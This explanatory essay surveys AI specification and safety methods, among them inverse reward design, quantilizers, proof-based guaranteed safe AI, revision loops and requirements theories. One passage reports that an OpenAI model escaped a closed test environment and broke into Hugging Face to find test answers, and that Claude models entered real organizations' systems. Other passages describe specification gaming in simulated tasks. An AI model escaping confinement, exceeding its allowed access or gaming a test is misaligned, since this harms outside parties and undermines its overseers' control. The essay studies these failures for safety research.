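Designers of AI systems often state a goal as a reward function, which scores each thing the system might do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that designers write such a function with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to drive to a target and expects it to meet only grass and dirt. Her reward function favours short routes and penalizes grass. It does not penalize lava, so if the robot comes to a field of lava and follows the function literally, it may drive into it.

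Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, not as its definition. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the situations they considered. Let w be the true reward function and w̃ the written one. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w))

Here V(w̃, w) is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how skilled the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true function from the written one.

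Suppose the training map offers a dirt path of four steps and a grassy short cut of two, and each step costs 1. Alice can either penalize grass, which sends the robot along the dirt path, or ignore it, which sends the robot over the short cut. She penalizes grass. With β = 1, the robot compares two hypotheses:

- **Alice minds grass**, at an extra cost of 3 a step. The dirt path is worth −4 and the short cut −8, so she would penalize grass with a probability of e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or 98 per cent.
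- **Alice does not mind grass.** The dirt path is worth −4 and the short cut −2, so the probability is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 12 per cent.

If the robot started with even odds, it should now be 89 per cent sure that she minds grass. But the training map has no lava, so each path is worth the same whether the penalty for stepping on lava is 0 or 100. The robot's odds on lava therefore stay the same, even if Alice's function explicitly gives lava a zero.

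The robot then needs a cautious way to act on its uncertainty. If it maximized the average of the plausible reward functions, it would behave as though that average were certain to be right. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of plausible functions and choose a route that does well even under the one that scores it lowest.

The method was tested in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. In the harder versions, the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers, and the designer had built no lava detector. The cautious robot still avoided lava much better than the literal one. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as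 a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to use the 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

Another version contained a loophole. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A reward function based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot drove to a target that both sensors identified.

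This helps considerably with omissions, because Alice never has to think of lava. But the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, gather more evidence in another way. They let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then infer the single reward function underlying them all.

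The main objection is that the robot can draw the wrong conclusion if its model of the designer is wrong. Suppose the short cut on the training map did cross some lava, and Alice overlooked it and wrote a function that sends the robot that way. If the true penalty for a step on lava were 100, a competent designer would almost never have written this function, so the robot wrongly infers that she doesn't mind lava and becomes more confident than before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leave systematic mistakes for later work.

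According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also assumes that the robot knows which reward functions Alice could have chosen from and how it would behave under each. The true function, or something close to it, must also be among the robot's hypotheses. If neither is, more evidence will only lead the robot to the best of the wrong hypotheses.

### Limiting how hard the system tries

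The robot that turned water into paperclips did harm because it kept going after the first few units, when its owner would have wanted it to stop. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system that holds back without being told where the harm begins. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution γ, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10 per cent.

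This choice makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. If c(a) is the cost of action a, which may be zero but not negative, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the reference behaviour, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

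Suppose the managers of a paperclip factory might propose any of a million plans with equal probability. One of the plans strips the factory's wiring for metal and does £10 million of damage, and the others do none. A plan chosen at random therefore does £10 of damage on average. If the wiring plan also yields the most paperclips, a maximizer always chooses it and does £10 million of damage. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so its expected damage is £1,000. To limit the damage this way, the engineer doesn't need to write a rule about wiring, and needs to know only that people's ordinary plans rarely do much harm.

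MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low. A system that aims only for a good enough result might achieve it by building a maximizer, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if people would hardly ever do it.

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness depend on its reference distribution. The limit that makes it safe also makes it less useful, because people want a superintelligence largely for plans they would almost never think of. If one human plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it. To find it reliably, the system would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the harm expected from an ordinary human plan.

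Repeated choices weaken the bound further when harm depends on a combination of them. Suppose a machine picks one ingredient a day, and only one sequence of ten makes an explosive. A 0.1-quantilizer can make each pick ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so the whole sequence can become ten billion times as likely. If each choice did separate harm, the total would still be at most ten times the ordinary total. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

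Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human attempts that scored best on that reward.

| Task | Stated reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all the attempts |
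|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to the finish | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same otherwise |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks by the designer's true measure. Simple imitation did even better on two of them, which may be partly due to a shortage of examples. There were only 380 recorded games of pinball, so the best 1 per cent is about four games. There were 3,835 attempts for the hopping robot.

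Carey also found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate an action's true value. If the stated reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Pinball was the one task that met the condition, because trapping the ball could only make a game worth less than its score. Yet the quantilizers did best at hopping, so the theory did not predict where they would help.

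### Proving safety against a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails. In Jackson's terms, the world model is E and the safety specification is R. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work towards such a system through its Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple.

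Unlike quantilizers, this approach does not tie the system to what people would do, so a superintelligence could carry out a novel plan as long as the verifier could show that it was safe. The difficulty is E. Suppose engineers prove that, in their model of the factory, a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, they can conclude only that the real chance of fire is at most about 1 per cent. A stronger proof would barely lower this figure, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model.

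Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that the dangers people most want to exclude are too complicated to model well enough. To prove that a new molecule will not harm anyone, for example, engineers would need an accurate model of the human body. They can allow for some ignorance by building a cautious model. If they don't know how fast a fire spreads, they can prove that a plan is safe for every speed within a wide range. This covers uncertainty about the quantities in the model but not about what the model leaves out.

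The method works better for narrower claims. Engineers can prove properties of the code that an AI system writes, or of the software that confines it, because the formal model then has to describe only a computer. As of 2026, nobody can use these methods to give strong assurances about how a leading AI model will behave. Krentsel and colleagues warn that developers often keep a proof manageable by formalizing only part of the requirements or the world, so a sound proof may certify "the wrong thing, persuasively".

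### Revising the specification in use

If nobody can certify that the requirements match the intent or that the model matches the world, people can still keep narrowing both gaps. Krentsel and colleagues propose an "assurance-revision loop" for software written by AI agents. It begins whenever new evidence reduces people's confidence in a program, before or after its release:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour.
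2. Determine whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the model of the world, the tests or a safeguard.
3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Have the agent write and test the program again.
5. Release it gradually, with rules for when to stop and a tested way to go back.

The second step distinguishes this loop from ordinary debugging. When the key-value store regenerated its test values instead of storing them, a programmer could have rejected that program and asked for another, but the next one might have exploited the same omission. In the loop, the team adds the requirement that the store keep whatever values users supply, and makes the test values unpredictable. It may also add a monitor that compares each value the store returns with the one the user wrote.

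Gradual release limits the damage from whatever the team has missed. The new program first runs on recorded requests, then on copies of live requests, without showing users its answers. It then serves a small group of users, and finally everyone. At every stage it has access only to what it needs. Monitors check the team's assumptions about the world as well as the program's output, so people may learn that an assumption has failed before the failure causes visible harm.

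The system also uses the loop to decide when to ask for human judgement. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should refer its first four-figure refund to a person, because no earlier judgement covers it. When nobody is available, Krentsel and colleagues would let it take only actions that people can reverse.

They don't test the whole loop, but most of its parts are established practice in running large internet services. They also point out that rules accumulate with use, because each correction adds one. The builders of early expert systems found that large collections of such rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. For instance, a rule that doubles a waiting time to cope with a slow web service should disappear once somebody fixes the service.

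### Searching for loopholes before release

People who write a specification can look for its flaws before it fails in use. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that reviewers search for programs that satisfy the requirements but defeat their intent. Testers usually attack a finished system, but AI safety researchers also want ways to attack the specification itself, preferably automatic ones that can keep pace with more capable systems. Theorem provers already do this by accident when they expose faulty mathematical statements.

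The engineer could give an AI system her rule that every order must lead to a delivery within seven days, and ask for the easiest ways to satisfy it that the factory's owner would hate. The system might suggest preventing orders by cutting the telephone line or charging a million dollars for a paperclip. She could then fix the rule before any machine followed it. A suggested loophole does no harm, unlike one that a machine exploits, so the search is worth doing even if it finds only some loopholes.

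Failing to find a loophole in a specification does not show that a stronger system would also fail. Suppose a search tries a million random plans and none of them exploits a loophole. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this result is compatible with a rate as high as three such plans per million. If the rate were that high, a stronger system that examined ten million plans would find about 30 of them, and it would choose one if it scored highest.

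Adding reviewers helps less if they all start from the same documents. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the reviewers may share the blind spots of the system they review, since none of them has new evidence about what people want or how the world works. Somebody also has to decide which proposed behaviours defeat the purpose, and in unfamiliar cases that takes human judgement.

### When the first failure cannot be undone

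Revising a specification after a failure works only if people notice the failure, survive it and still control the system afterwards. A superintelligence might make a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct the specification.

An obvious precaution, which Krentsel and colleagues suggest for unanswered questions, is to let the system take reversible actions but require explicit approval for any that are irreversible or externally visible. This is often practical for software, since engineers can save a copy of a computer's state and restore it later. But someone also has to specify what counts as "reversible" in the real world. Restoring a computer does not make people forget a message they have read. And if the system proposes an irreversible plan that its owners do not fully understand, their approval is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

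Gradual release has a similar weakness, because some failures appear only at full scale. One machine that buys spare steel for a factory harms nobody, but ten thousand such machines could leave hospitals without steel. A system might also behave well while its access is limited because harmful plans are not yet worth trying.

The cautious reading of a reward function, the quantilizer's limit and the proof against a world model therefore matter most here, because they do not need an earlier failure. They rely respectively on a model of the designer, a reference distribution and a model of the world, which people must get right at the first attempt. Using several methods together should help. If three safeguards each miss 1 per cent of dangerous plans, one dangerous plan in a million gets past all three when their errors are independent, but one in a hundred does when they all miss the same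 plans. A system that searches for plans that pass every check would be looking for those shared failures, so engineers should not rely on the lower figure.

### Requirements on the superintelligence itself

Kaindl and Ferdigg would put requirements on the superintelligence earlier, while people are building it. They expect existing methods to be enough for limiting what it can do, but not for shaping its motives. Bostrom's list of limits includes confinement, automatic shutdown, stunting (restricting the system's mental abilities), and incentives, such as rewards it can get only by cooperating. His methods for shaping motives include limiting the system's ambitions, as a quantilizer does in a way, and specifying its values indirectly, which resembles inverse reward design. Another method is to start with a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent.

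Two incidents that Krentsel and colleagues describe test the first half of this view. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for the environment. It reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise.

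In both cases the domain assumption that the environment was closed was false, and the requirements also had gaps. The OpenAI task did not state that the model had to work out its answers inside the environment, and nothing required the Claude models to stop and report when the environment contradicted its description. Independent analysts of the Hugging Face incident said that established security practice would have removed the open route and the exposed passwords it depended on. This partly supports Kaindl and Ferdigg, since the methods existed and people had failed to apply them. But even though present models are not superintelligent, one had already found a flaw in its confinement that nobody knew about.

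For the second half, Kaindl and Ferdigg want a new theory. They start from a formula that Ivan Jureta and colleagues proposed in 2008 as a more realistic version of Jackson and Zave's. In simplified form it is

K, P |~ G, Q, A

K stands for the domain assumptions, which Jackson called E. Engineers have to find plans P that achieve people's goals G. Q contains the qualities people want, including vague ones such as "deliver promptly" and measurable ones such as "deliver within seven days". A contains people's attitudes, such as preferring cheap paperclips to fast delivery.

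The formula differs from E, S ⊢ R in two ways. First, Jackson's requirements are all compulsory, whereas attitudes let people rank solutions and treat some wishes as optional. Second, |~ is a weaker kind of consequence than ⊢. New information can't cancel a conclusion that follows in ordinary logic, but engineers can withdraw a conclusion reached with |~ when they learn something new, as a machine using McCarthy's method does when somebody mentions that the boat leaks. The formula therefore allows for missing assumptions, but it doesn't supply them.

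In 2014 Jureta and colleagues extended the theory to adaptive systems, which detect when they are failing their requirements and switch to another arrangement engineers have prepared. Kaindl and Ferdigg object that every goal in these theories still belongs to the people who want the system. A superintelligence would form its own goals while it runs, so they call for a theory that includes both sets of goals, requires the two sets to agree, and allows the system's goals to change.

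They do not write the new formula, and a first attempt shows why it is hard. Let G_s(t) be the goals that the system has at time t. The engineers would want

K, P, G_s(t) |~ G, Q, A for every time t

Some new goals are only steps towards old ones, as when a machine that makes paperclips decides to buy wire. Even these can do harm, since the same machine might decide to take over the steel mill. The engineers cannot check goals that do not exist yet. They could add to K the assumption that the system will adopt only harmless goals, but that is what they were trying to guarantee. They could instead give the system a rule for accepting new goals, such as "adopt a goal only if it serves what people want". They would then have to ground the rule and ask what it omits, as with any other specification.

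Later work in requirements engineering has a narrower aim, which is to decide in advance when an AI agent must hand over to a person. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extend van Lamsweerde and Letier's method of goals and obstacles. They worry about agents that fail with confidence, such as a medical agent that mistakes a harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock. A warning after the agent has started to act would be too late, so they want engineers to set the limits at design time.

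Their agent calculates a risk score from its record of dealings with the user:

score = min(1, P × S / T)

P (not the plan in Jureta's formula) starts at 0.1 and grows with each prompt the agent sends. S rises when the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust and starts at 1. While the score is below 0.6, the agent normally carries on. At 0.6 or above, it must choose a more protective action, and above a higher limit a person takes over. In an example about medication reminders, the score is 0.27 after the resident ignores two prompts and 0.56 after five.

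In simulations, silent failures fell almost to zero, compared with 96 per cent for a system that relied only on sensors. This comparison favours the score, which does not need working sensors. However, the score measures how badly the agent is getting on with its user, not how much harm the next action could do. Before the agent has sent any prompts, P is 0.1 and T is 1, so S would have to reach 6 to trigger the limit, and in the medication example S was 1.58. An agent could therefore have a low score when it gave the mistaken shock, if that was its first action.

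Almohammadi and colleagues also applied their rule to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 scenarios that tempt agents into harmful tasks. It helped only the two models that already refused more than 80 per cent of the time, raising one's refusal rate from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that the rule amplifies a model's safety training but cannot replace it.
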